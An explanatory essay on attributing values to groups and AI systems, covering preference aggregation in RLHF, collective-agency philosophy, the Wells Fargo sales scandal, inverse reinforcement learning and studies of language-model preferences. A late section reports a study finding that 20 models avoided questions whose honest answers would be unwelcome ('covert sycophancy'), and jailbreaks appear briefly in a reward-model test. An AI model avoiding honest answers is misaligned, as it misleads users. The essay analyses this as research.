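Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores. It trains a model to produce a mix of answers that raters prefer at least half the time, on average, to any other mix. In Condorcet's cycle, the model gives each answer a third of the time. In the 60–40 case, it always gives A, so 40 percent of raters get the answer they like least. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes instead giving groups of raters influence in proportion to their size.

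Real reward models have a further problem because they calculate scores from features that many answers share, so raising one answer's score can change others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. This violates Arrow's unanimity condition, which the Borda count itself satisfies.

### Training on ratings from different people

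Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested several of these choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related questions, then used the ratings to train seven fairly small language models. On average, about three people rated each answer for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. People rating the same answer gave different ratings about 85 percent of the time.

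The researchers dealt with this disagreement in five ways and compared the toxicity of the resulting models with that of untrained versions.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

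Training only on unanimous ratings probably did badly in part because it discarded most of the data. Majority voting's weak result is less likely to be due to the amount of data, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average still partly reflects the views of a minority who found an answer very toxic.

The results also depended on whose ratings the researchers used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. That difference was less than half the gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, as did models trained on White participants' ratings compared with Black participants' ratings.

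These groups were far from unanimous, so "women's values" would be a poor description of what the models learned from women. A lower toxicity score also isn't evidence that a model represents its raters more faithfully. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the scores, although its scores matched those of human experts 85 percent of the time.

### Keeping track of who wrote or chose what

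Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people judged the answer differently, even if nobody recorded why. They tested this on a data set in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The test included jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

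An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data rated the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of the jailbreaks. One version of the new model, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, did so for 13 percent. This version picked the more helpful answer to harmless requests 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

Other researchers keep track of who wrote each text. Language models usually learn from documents in random order, with no sign of which ones share an author. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, call this an ecological fallacy, but they use the term in a different sense, to mean treating one person's texts as unrelated. They further trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about seven million documents from 117,656 authors, keeping each author's texts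 together.

The new model scored 67.1 out of 100 at identifying people's stance on issues such as abortion from their tweets. The original model scored 64.3 when it read each tweet alone and 63.0 when it also read the author's earlier tweets, so it needed the extra training to benefit from them. These results concern predictions about individual authors and don't show how a model should combine the views of authors who disagree.

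*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) keeps annotators' preferences separate until an answer has to be chosen. Its reward model learns a small set of scoring functions that all annotators share, along with a set of weights for each annotator. Adding up the functions with one person's weights gives that person's reward model. An explicit voting rule then chooses between answers. In the 60–40 case, the Borda count would still choose B and majority voting would still choose A, but the designers would have to pick the rule themselves and could see whose preferences it had overridden.

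## When does an institution hold a value of its own?

Combining employees' preferences gives a summary of what they want, or at most a decision. The claim that the engineering firm itself values generosity goes further, and philosophers disagree about what would make it true. Most of their work concerns what groups believe or intend, but it extends to values. For example, Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, treats group preference as parallel to group belief.

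### Do most members have to share it?

The British philosopher Anthony Quinton treated statements about a group's attitudes as shorthand for describing its members. On this summative view, a firm values generosity if and only if all or most of its members do. The view works best for groups that have no way of making decisions, such as people born in the same year, because a claim about such a group's values can only describe its members.

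The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* sets out the main counterexamples to the summative view. Suppose every member of a philosophy department privately thinks that eating meat is wrong, but none of them admits it for fear of how colleagues would react. It would be odd to attribute the opinion to the department. A defender of the view can add that members must also know that most of them agree. But suppose a company appoints the same people to two committees, one on the dress code and one on the phone system. They all think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that they agree. The dress code committee may well hold that opinion, but it seems wrong to attribute it to the phone committee.

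The hardest case for the summative view is a group that takes a position none of its members holds. Politicians might vote to ban a medical procedure because their constituents demand it, although none of them personally thinks the law should forbid it. A defender of this view can reply that the politicians have only agreed to act as if they held the position. The reply has some force for values, because a single vote is weak evidence of a lasting tendency, but it becomes less convincing if the group votes the same way for twenty years.

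### Joint commitments and decision structures

Margaret Gilbert argues instead that a group holds an attitude when its members jointly commit to holding it "as a body". The commitment takes effect once every member has openly expressed willingness, and no member can cancel it alone. Members don't have to hold the attitude personally, but when they act for the group they must not contradict it unless they make clear that they are giving a personal opinion.

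Her account works well for small groups. Suppose the engineering firm's three directors agree to put safety before profit, and one of them later proposes a cheaper, riskier supplier. The others can disagree with her, but they can also complain that she is going back on a commitment. The summative view does not easily explain that complaint.

Large organisations are a harder case. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela objects that a worker on IBM's assembly line has never expressed willingness to be committed to the company's view of its profits. Gilbert suggests that the board makes the commitment and that, by convention, the board's view counts as the company's.

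The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that accounts like Gilbert's don't distinguish what a group believes from what it has agreed to say. A tobacco company's directors might all know that smoking is harmful but agree, to protect profits, on an official position that it isn't. If joint acceptance were enough for belief, the company would believe that position and so would not be lying. Similarly, a firm would hold the values in its official statement even if its directors had agreed on that statement to impress customers.

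In Lackey's own account, a group holds a belief only if a substantial share of the members with decision-making authority actually hold it and their reasons for it fit together. Shokri calls this "modified summativism". It explains the tobacco company case well but has difficulty explaining any group that seems to act on a view none of its decision-makers accepts.

Peter French looked at how a company makes decisions. His "corporate internal decision structure" consists of an organisation chart, which determines who decides what, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. If directors follow the structure, their votes become an act of the company, done for the company's reasons, even if one director voted out of ambition and another to please the chair. The account suits large companies, where most employees never agree to anything on the company's behalf. It is harder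 to apply when managers reward behaviour that departs from official policy, because an observer must first work out which rules are actually in force.

### The discursive dilemma

Christian List and Philip Pettit have the best-known argument that a group's attitudes can come apart from its members'. It starts from a problem that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges. Under the law, a defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges reach these views:

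| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority's views are inconsistent. Two judges think there was a valid contract, and two think there was a breach. A valid contract and a breach together make the defendant liable, yet two judges find the defendant not liable. The inconsistency arises because only Judge 3 thinks there was both a valid contract and a breach.

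The defendant wins if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the two premises and accepts the conclusion that follows. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its majority on every question may contradict itself, so staying consistent sometimes means overruling a majority.

### The impossibility theorem

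List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. Their theorem concerns groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. It assumes that each person's judgements are complete (accepting every statement or its negation), consistent (never accepting both) and deductively closed (accepting whatever follows from the rest). No rule can always give the group judgements with these same three properties while also meeting three conditions:

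- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

Two of the three judges accept "there was a valid contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "these are not both true". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the rule must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them all, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness makes the group accept that there was both a valid contract and a breach, though it has rejected each of those claims.

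The argument extends to larger courts. Adding one judge who accepts both premises and another who rejects both gives each of the three statements one more supporter, so the problem remains for every larger odd number of judges. With an even number, a tie is enough to cause a problem, because a statement and its negation then have equal support and the rule must accept both or neither.

Arrow's theorem on rankings is closely related, but a companion paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), points out that it doesn't apply directly to connected judgements. Systematicity is the condition most open to dispute, as List and Pettit acknowledge, since a group may have good reason to treat some questions as more basic than others.

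Many groups never run into the problem. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The person in the middle always agrees with the majority, so the majority's views are as consistent as that person's. Other groups avoid the problem by letting directors settle conflicts, which violates anonymity, or by deciding the premises first, which violates systematicity.

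### How a group can adopt a conclusion nobody accepts

Deciding by premises can produce a result that every member opposes. In another example from List and Pettit, workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective, and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
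|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the workers decide by premises, the company buys the guard. A visitor might conclude that the workers value safety more than pay, although all three would have voted against the purchase. Their opposition wouldn't have shown that they care little about safety either, because Worker 1 thinks the guard won't work, Worker 2 thinks the danger is slight, and Worker 3 can't spare the money.

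Groups have reasons to bind themselves in this way. A promotions committee has to apply its criteria, and a trust has to follow its instructions. Past decisions can also serve as premises for later ones. In List and Pettit's example, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it has also ruled out borrowing, it must accept the cuts or abandon an earlier promise, even if most members dislike the cuts. The same applies to members who joined in August and never voted on taxes or defence.

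List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group's attitudes are not a simple function of its members' attitudes. Suppose that in a second court, two judges think there was a breach but no valid contract, and the third thinks there were both. The votes on liability are again two to one in the defendant's favour. But this time a majority rejects the premise that there was a valid contract, so a court that decides by premises finds the defendant not liable. The judges' opinions on liability are split the same way in both courts, yet the verdicts are opposite, so nobody could work out either verdict from those opinions alone.

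The judges' opinions on all the questions, together with the voting procedure, still determine the verdict. The argument therefore shows that a group's views cannot always match its members' views question by question, but it does not show that the group has a mind independent of its members.

In their later theory of group agents, List and Pettit add that such a group can itself be an agent, under much the same conditions as List sets for corporate attitudes. The theory's best examples are courts and parties that keep their judgements consistent over many years. It is much harder to treat a committee as an agent if it decides by premises when it likes the result and by conclusions when it doesn't, even though it votes, keeps minutes and issues decisions.

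### Is it only shorthand?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the court has an attitude of its own. "The court thinks he is liable" may be just shorthand for the judges' opinions and the court's procedure. This view is more plausible than Quinton's because it covers rules as well as members, and so allows for verdicts that most judges reject. Other sceptics regard such statements as useful metaphors that are strictly false.

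The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to take the statements literally. People hold companies responsible for what they do, as in lawsuits against tobacco companies, and responsibility seems to require intention. Attributing attitudes to groups also helps to predict and explain their behaviour. These are good objections to the metaphor view, but they don't refute the shorthand view. A shorthand statement can be true and useful for prediction, and a legal system can make companies liable without settling whether they have minds.

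The dispute also has limited practical importance, because someone who wants to know whether a firm will treat her generously needs to look at its rules and decisions whichever view is correct.

### What counts as evidence of an institution's value?

Budgets are useful evidence because they show what an institution gives up. A donation that forces the engineering firm to delay new equipment is better evidence of its priorities than one that lowers its tax bill. Promotions and bonuses show which conduct the firm wants more of, and sanctions show which breaches it takes seriously. An observer has to look at these together, because a firm can punish dishonesty while promoting people whose results depend on it.

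Conduct that continues after the staff change is especially informative. If new employees behave like the people they replaced, the firm's rules, incentives or training probably explain more of that conduct than anyone's personal values do. But the firm may be hiring similar people each time, or newcomers may follow an unpopular norm because they think their colleagues support it.

### Wells Fargo's stated values and its sales goals

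According to Quartz's *Wells Fargo just became the poster child for when external and internal values don't match*, the American bank had a 37-page "Vision and Values" brochure that used the word "trust" 24 times. In it, the bank advised anyone judging a company's ethics: "don't listen to what its people say. Watch what they do."

In September 2016, regulators announced settlements with Wells Fargo over accounts that branch staff had opened without customers' permission. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors commissioned from outside lawyers, drew on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. The directors found a growing conflict between the bank's stated values and its retail division's sales goals.

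The division's pay and promotions favoured sales. In early 2012, a branch banker could earn a quarterly bonus of $250 for about nine qualifying sales a day and $800 for 13. Managers at all levels were commonly promoted for their sales, though not in every region. Executives set targets that they expected only half the regions to meet. When Arizona rose from last to first in the sales rankings, the division sent Arizona's regional head to teach her methods elsewhere, although some of her managers had encouraged staff to sell customers duplicate accounts they didn't need.

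The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016, but employees also feared losing their jobs if they missed their targets. Senior managers learned that the bank was dismissing about 1 percent of the division's staff each year for violations, and took this as proof that the other 99 percent were behaving well.

Staff opinion differed from both the brochure and the incentives. Many employees complained that the goals were too high and encouraged bad behaviour, and some regional leaders challenged them. Yet the headline results of staff surveys were positive, and the directors later said this was partly why the bank failed to understand the problem. An observer who relied on the surveys would have missed both the pressure and the objections to it.

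The practice also outlasted many of the people involved. Between 2011 and 2015, annual staff turnover in the division was at least 30 percent and reached 41 percent. Reported allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and nearly tripled per employee. The share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial sum fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012.

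This is good evidence that branch staff's personal values were not the cause. It is weaker evidence that the bank as a whole held a value, because the same executive, Carrie Tolstedt, ran the division from 2007 to 2016. Regional managers mattered too. In Los Angeles, the share of new accounts with money in them was below the division's average until the regional head moved to Florida in 2009, and above average afterwards. She continued to press for sales in Florida, where the share had dropped to about 71 percent by September 2012. But Los Angeles and neighbouring Orange County still had the most accounts that staff might have funded by secretly moving customers' money, so her departure hadn't ended the problem there.

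Conduct improved after 2013 as the bank eased its sales goals and increased its monitoring. It abolished the goals in October 2016. The bank's stated values hardly explain either the decline or the recovery, since Wells Fargo later described them as "enduring". The safest conclusion is that the retail division's incentives put sales ahead of customers' needs for several years. The directors' account of who was to blame calls for more caution, because they were judging their own board as well as management, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed.

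### A formal test for collective agency

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a way to test whether a set of agents acts as one. A group passes if treating it as a single agent with a goal correctly predicts what it does, including when circumstances change. The test does not consider what members think of each other. It is meant mainly for groups of AI agents but applies to any group.

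In the main version of the test, something counts as an agent with a given utility function if it always chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility, given how everything else behaves. Even a stone qualifies if the utility function gives every outcome the same value, because every choice is then equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would behave differently in some other circumstances.

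To apply the test to a group, a researcher builds a detailed model of the members and a simpler one in which the group is a single decision-maker. She then changes something in the detailed model, such as one member's preferences, and makes the corresponding change in the simpler one. The models must still agree on what the group does:

P(τ(V); y) = P*(V*; ω(y))

Here y is the change to the detailed model, and ω translates it into a change to the simpler one. V is what happens in the detailed model, τ summarises it at the level of the group, and V* is what happens in the simpler model. P and P* are the two models' probabilities. If the two sides match for every change under consideration, and the single decision-maker meets the definition of an agent, the group counts as a collective agent.

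Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. The critic predicts the reward for each action and aims only to make its predictions accurate. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose the critic has learned that action A earns 3 points and action B earns 5, so the actor chooses B. If the rewards are swapped, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches to A. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the pair behaves like one agent that does. If the critic stopped learning before the swap, the actor would keep choosing B, and the pair would no longer behave like an agent that aims at the reward.

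Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. A citizen's utility was aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d vary from person to person. They reduced some citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. They compared the errors of these predictions with those from assuming that nothing would change.

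| Voting method | Error, assuming no change | Error, country as one agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.25 | 0.06 | 95% smaller |
| Median | 1.25 | 0.14 | 89% smaller |
| Random dictator | 4.65 | 5.08 | 9% larger |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method picks the level with the highest total utility and charges voters for the losses their votes impose on others, which gives them a reason to vote honestly. The median method picks the middle of the levels citizens propose. The random dictator method lets one randomly chosen citizen decide.

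The success of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method partly follows from the form of the citizens' utility functions. They add up to another function of the same form, so the country behaves like one very large citizen. The median result is more informative because that method doesn't add up utilities. The random dictator's failure is harder to interpret because the outcome depends on who is drawn, even when nobody's preferences change.

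Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. To run the same test on Wells Fargo, a researcher would need to know how its retail division would have behaved under different incentives. The bank's history provides a hint, because once funded accounts counted towards staff targets and bonuses, some employees moved customers' money between accounts to make new ones look funded. Employees had a reason to do this if they were trying to raise their sales figures, but not if they were trying to serve customers.

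## Why does behaviour not settle which values produced it?

The inference about Wells Fargo's employees relied on asking what someone would have to want for their conduct to make sense. People often infer aims this way, but several aims may explain the same conduct, and some conduct comes from habit or error.

### Choices that fit a utility function

In the 1930s and 1940s, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy instead of what they say. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first.

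Suppose two employees at the engineering firm, Maria and Tom, each spend £12 a week on coffee for themselves and cakes for their colleagues.

| Week | Price of a coffee | Price of a cake | Maria buys | Tom buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 8 coffees, 2 cakes | 2 coffees, 5 cakes |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 2 coffees, 8 cakes | 5 coffees, 2 cakes |

In week 1, Tom could have bought his week 2 basket for £9, and in week 2 he could have bought his week 1 basket for £9. He chose the other basket each time, so he has revealed a preference for each basket over the other, which is a cycle. Maria's choices contain no cycle, because in each week her other basket would have cost £18, more than she had.

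In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits a utility function in which more is always better if and only if it contains no cycle of this kind. A cycle is a chain of any number of baskets that leads back to its start. The shopper could have afforded each basket when she bought the one before it, and at least one would have cost less than she spent on the one before it. If there is no such cycle, the purchases also fit a utility function that has no sudden jumps and in which extra units never add more utility than earlier ones did.

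Maria's purchases fit a function that adds the square root of the number of coffees to the square root of the number of cakes. Her week 1 basket scores about 4.24, the highest score possible with £12. But she could have made the same purchases by spending two-thirds of her money on whichever item was cheaper, without weighing up her options. She may also have eaten the cakes herself. Passing Afriat's test shows only that her choices can be described as if she were maximising a utility function.

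The test is sometimes impossible to fail. If prices stay the same while a shopper's income rises every week, and she always spends all of it, her purchases can't form a cycle even if she picks goods at random.

Failing the test doesn't show that Tom lacks values either. He may have changed his mind between the two weeks. Or he may enjoy buying whatever is expensive, so a £2 cake and a £1 cake are different goods to him, and the cycle disappears once the observer describes his options that way. Researchers now fit utility functions to language models' choices too, and a good fit has the same limits.

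### Working backwards from conduct to a goal

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that maximise the numerical rewards it receives over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the rewards that behaviour would maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000.

Suppose an employee walks home along a canal, which takes 20 minutes, instead of along a main road, which takes 15. If each minute of walking lowers her reward by one point, the canal must be worth at least five points more to her than the road. She might love the water or hate the traffic. Without the assumption that walking lowers her reward, she might also be indifferent to everything, because a reward that is always zero fits any behaviour.

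Ng and Russell looked for rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out indifference, but only by adding a rule for choosing between goals that fit the behaviour, since nothing the walker does is evidence against indifference.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because the scale of the rewards is as arbitrary as the scale of utilities. Observing the walker in other settings can remove much of the rest. If she still takes the canal on Sundays, when the road is closed to cars, traffic can't be the whole explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite earlier work showing that observing a person in a wide enough range of environments resolves this sort of ambiguity, provided that the person always acts optimally. Their own paper examines the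 case where the person doesn't.

### The same conduct from opposite goals

A father who loses at chess to his daughter may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants her to win. Armstrong and Mindermann treat conduct as the joint product of a goal and a "planner", which is whatever turns the goal into action, including skill, habits and biases. In symbols:

p(R) = π

R is the reward function that represents the goal, p is the planner, and π is the policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

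For example, suppose an employee gives £10 to every charity collector who asks. Her conduct has at least three explanations.

| Explanation | Goal | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Generous and rational | Giving scores 1, refusing scores 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
| Miserly and self-defeating | Giving scores −1, refusing scores 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Habit without a goal | Both score 0 | Gives £10 whatever the scores are |

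Suppose a planner p pursuing a goal R explains an agent's behaviour. Let −p be a planner that treats every goal as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the goal leaves the behaviour unchanged. The behaviour could also come from habit, since a planner that ignores its goal and always produces the observed behaviour π is compatible with every possible R. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

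More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. The father's policy includes how he plays against every opponent. If he beats everyone except his daughter, most people would conclude that he loses to her on purpose, but they would be assuming that he is just as capable when he plays her.

The ambiguity matters to anyone building a machine to serve a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the machine's failure by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best it could have achieved, judged by a given goal. Using a result by Everitt and others, they show that whatever the machine does, its regret under some goal is at least half the largest regret possible. The person's conduct rules out no goal, so that goal could be the person's.

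### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They argue that choosing the simplest theory doesn't identify the right goal.

If a program describes a person's planner and goal, adding a short instruction to apply one to the other produces her policy. No such explanation of her behaviour can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. Two explanations come close to this minimum. One attributes everything she does to habit, so it consists of the policy plus a note that she wants nothing. The other says that her only goal is to do exactly what the policy prescribes.

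An explanation of behaviour that people would find sensible is probably longer than a description of the behaviour alone, because it must also separate what a person wants from her mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A description of their behaviour includes only what each buyer would pay, but a sensible explanation must also specify how much of that price is a mistake, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also vary between cultures and individuals. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for one answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, some changed their minds about which answer was rational.

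Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that sensible explanations are longer. They support this with such examples and with the long failure to find a simple formula for human rationality. Their argument also requires a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character. The self-defeating twin is harder to avoid, because reversing both a goal and its planner adds little more than two minus signs. In any ordinary language, a person's real goal and its opposite are therefore about equally simple.

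### What extra assumptions can add

Nobody would seriously call the charity donor a miser who acts against their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, but argue that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely.

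Evolution does not justify assuming that a creature's actions serve its purposes. A miser who defeats his own purposes by giving money away acts exactly as a generous donor does, so natural selection would favour both equally. Training has the same limitation, because a company that rewards a chatbot for its answers gives the same reward to any two systems that answer alike.

Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often. The usual reward model for chatbots has the same form, treating disagreement between raters as noise. The assumption works badly when mistakes are systematic. Someone who buys a biscuit every afternoon and regrets it every evening will appear to value biscuits above her health. Owain Evans and others have estimated preferences together with particular biases, such as impatience. This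 helps if the researchers have thought of the right biases, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model can lead to confident but disastrous decisions.

Studies of language models need such assumptions too. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models to choose between pairs of tasks and start work on the one they chose. Several models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the prompt. Wang and colleagues treated this as a bias and removed it before estimating which tasks the models preferred. That is sensible, but the choices alone don't rule out that a model prefers whatever comes first.

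Wang and colleagues also found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which they call covert sycophancy. They define a preference as a disposition to choose, so the avoidance counts as a preference whatever its cause. But "sycophancy" suggests a motive, and a model might also avoid such questions because it was trained to be careful with people's feelings, or because it tends to answer them badly.

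Varying the setting could help separate these explanations. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts econometricians, who mostly study choices that people happened to make, with reinforcement learning researchers, who can run simulations as often as they like. Researchers testing a chatbot have some of this freedom, because they can give identical copies the same choice with one detail changed. For instance, they could tell the model that the person asking wants blunt criticism. If it then stopped avoiding the question, a general inability to answer would be a less likely explanation. But no change of setting can distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that has the opposite goal and always acts against it, because both would make the same choice every time.

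### Separating beliefs from preferences

Even a rational choice depends on beliefs as well as values. Suppose a language model is asked whether a patient is ill. If it estimates a 60 percent chance of illness, answering "ill" makes sense even if it treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. If it estimates a 10 percent chance, the same answer makes sense only if it treats a missed illness as at least nine times as bad as a false alarm, because the patient is nine times as likely to be healthy as ill.

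Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore measured beliefs separately. They gave models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. They asked for the probability that the patient had the condition, and separately asked the model to diagnose the patient as ill or well, or to defer the decision. If p is the stated probability of illness, the expected costs are:

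- diagnosing "ill": (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- diagnosing "well": p × cost of a missed illness
- deferring: a fixed cost

Yamin and colleagues looked for the relative costs that best explained each model's choices, given its stated probabilities. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often the models made the choice a perfectly rational agent would make with the same probabilities and costs.

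| Model | Using costs the model reported | Using costs fitted to its choices | Using fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' own descriptions of their priorities predicted their choices poorly. The comparison favoured the fitted costs, though, because Yamin and colleagues tested them on the same choices they were derived from. In some tasks the models also deferred nearly every time, which is easy to match by giving deferral a cost close to zero.

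Beliefs and preferences turned out not to be fully separate. If they were independent, telling a model the correct probability would change its beliefs but not its preferences. Yamin and colleagues used this assumption to predict how much the information would improve each model's decisions, but the predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they also refitted the preferences to the new choices, the correlation rose to 0.75. Some of that rise is unsurprising, because the refitted preferences already reflected the choices they were helping to predict. But the preferences did change. Once the prompt stated the probability, the models chose as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis.

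The method also relies on models to report their beliefs accurately. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10 percent in the stated probabilities changed the typical cost estimate by no more than 2.5 percent, and that asking for probabilities in other ways gave similar results. These checks make noise and wording less of a concern, but a model could still consistently report one probability and act on another. The analysis also assumes that the models seek low costs. A model that sought high costs, with every cost reversed, would fit the data equally well.

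### Evidence from inside the system

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerns what can be learned from conduct, but two systems that behave identically may work differently inside. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) recall the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, "Blockhead", which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant database of possible exchanges. Someone who opened it up would see at once that it wasn't working anything out. (Language models memorise some of their training text but also produce new text, so they are not literally Blockheads.)

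Researchers can examine the inner workings of a language model more easily than those of a person. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the whole process leading from a menu of options to a model's choice is open to inspection. They limit the model's answer to a single token (a word or part of a word) and compare the scores the model computes for the possible answers. The gap between the scores shows how strongly the model favours an option, but it doesn't show why.

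To find out why an AI system behaves as it does, researchers need to know what its internal numbers represent and how the system uses them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) calls for methods that describe AI systems in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and desires. In its account of the paper, the technology news site The Decoder distinguishes finding the concept of a bridge in a system from finding the belief that the bridge is red, or the desire to win.

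Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the information affects what the model does. Millière and Buckner describe a stronger test, in which researchers change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes. In one experiment, erasing information about whether words were singular or plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. A researcher could test for a goal in the same way, by altering the state that seems to represent it and checking whether the model starts to pursue something else.

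Examining a program's internals could distinguish a habit from a goal, but it may not show whether the program pursues its values or acts against them. Suppose a researcher finds that a program stores a number for each option and always picks the lowest. The numbers could measure how bad each option is, in which case the program chooses well, or how good it is, in which case the program defeats itself. To tell which, she would have to know how else the program uses the numbers, such as whether it relies on them when it describes options as good or bad.

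*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that internal evidence has to be combined with behavioural evidence. It considers methods that classify an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention by its function. A state functions as a desire partly because it tends to steer behaviour towards some outcome, so a researcher has to study that behaviour before calling the state a desire.

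### Is being interpretable as having a value enough?

The argument so far has assumed that what someone values is a hidden fact the observer has to discover. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett took a different view, known as interpretationism or interpretivism. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing*, on this view having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that make sense as rational in light of them. Dennett wrote in 1981 that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is "in the fullest ...". Applied to values, the view implies that a chatbot values honesty if the best overall interpretation of its behaviour includes valuing honesty.

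The view makes questions about AI systems easier to investigate. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that it doesn't require consciousness, sentience or intelligence, and that even very simple creatures could have attitudes. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a language agent, a program that combines a language model with a memory and the ability to plan and act. The agent has many conversations in the course of a day, and a Valentine's Day party gradually takes shape. Without the goal of holding a successful party, there is little to connect the conversations or explain the result. (Holding a party is a short-term goal, however, and a value would have to guide the agent's conduct well beyond Valentine's Day.)

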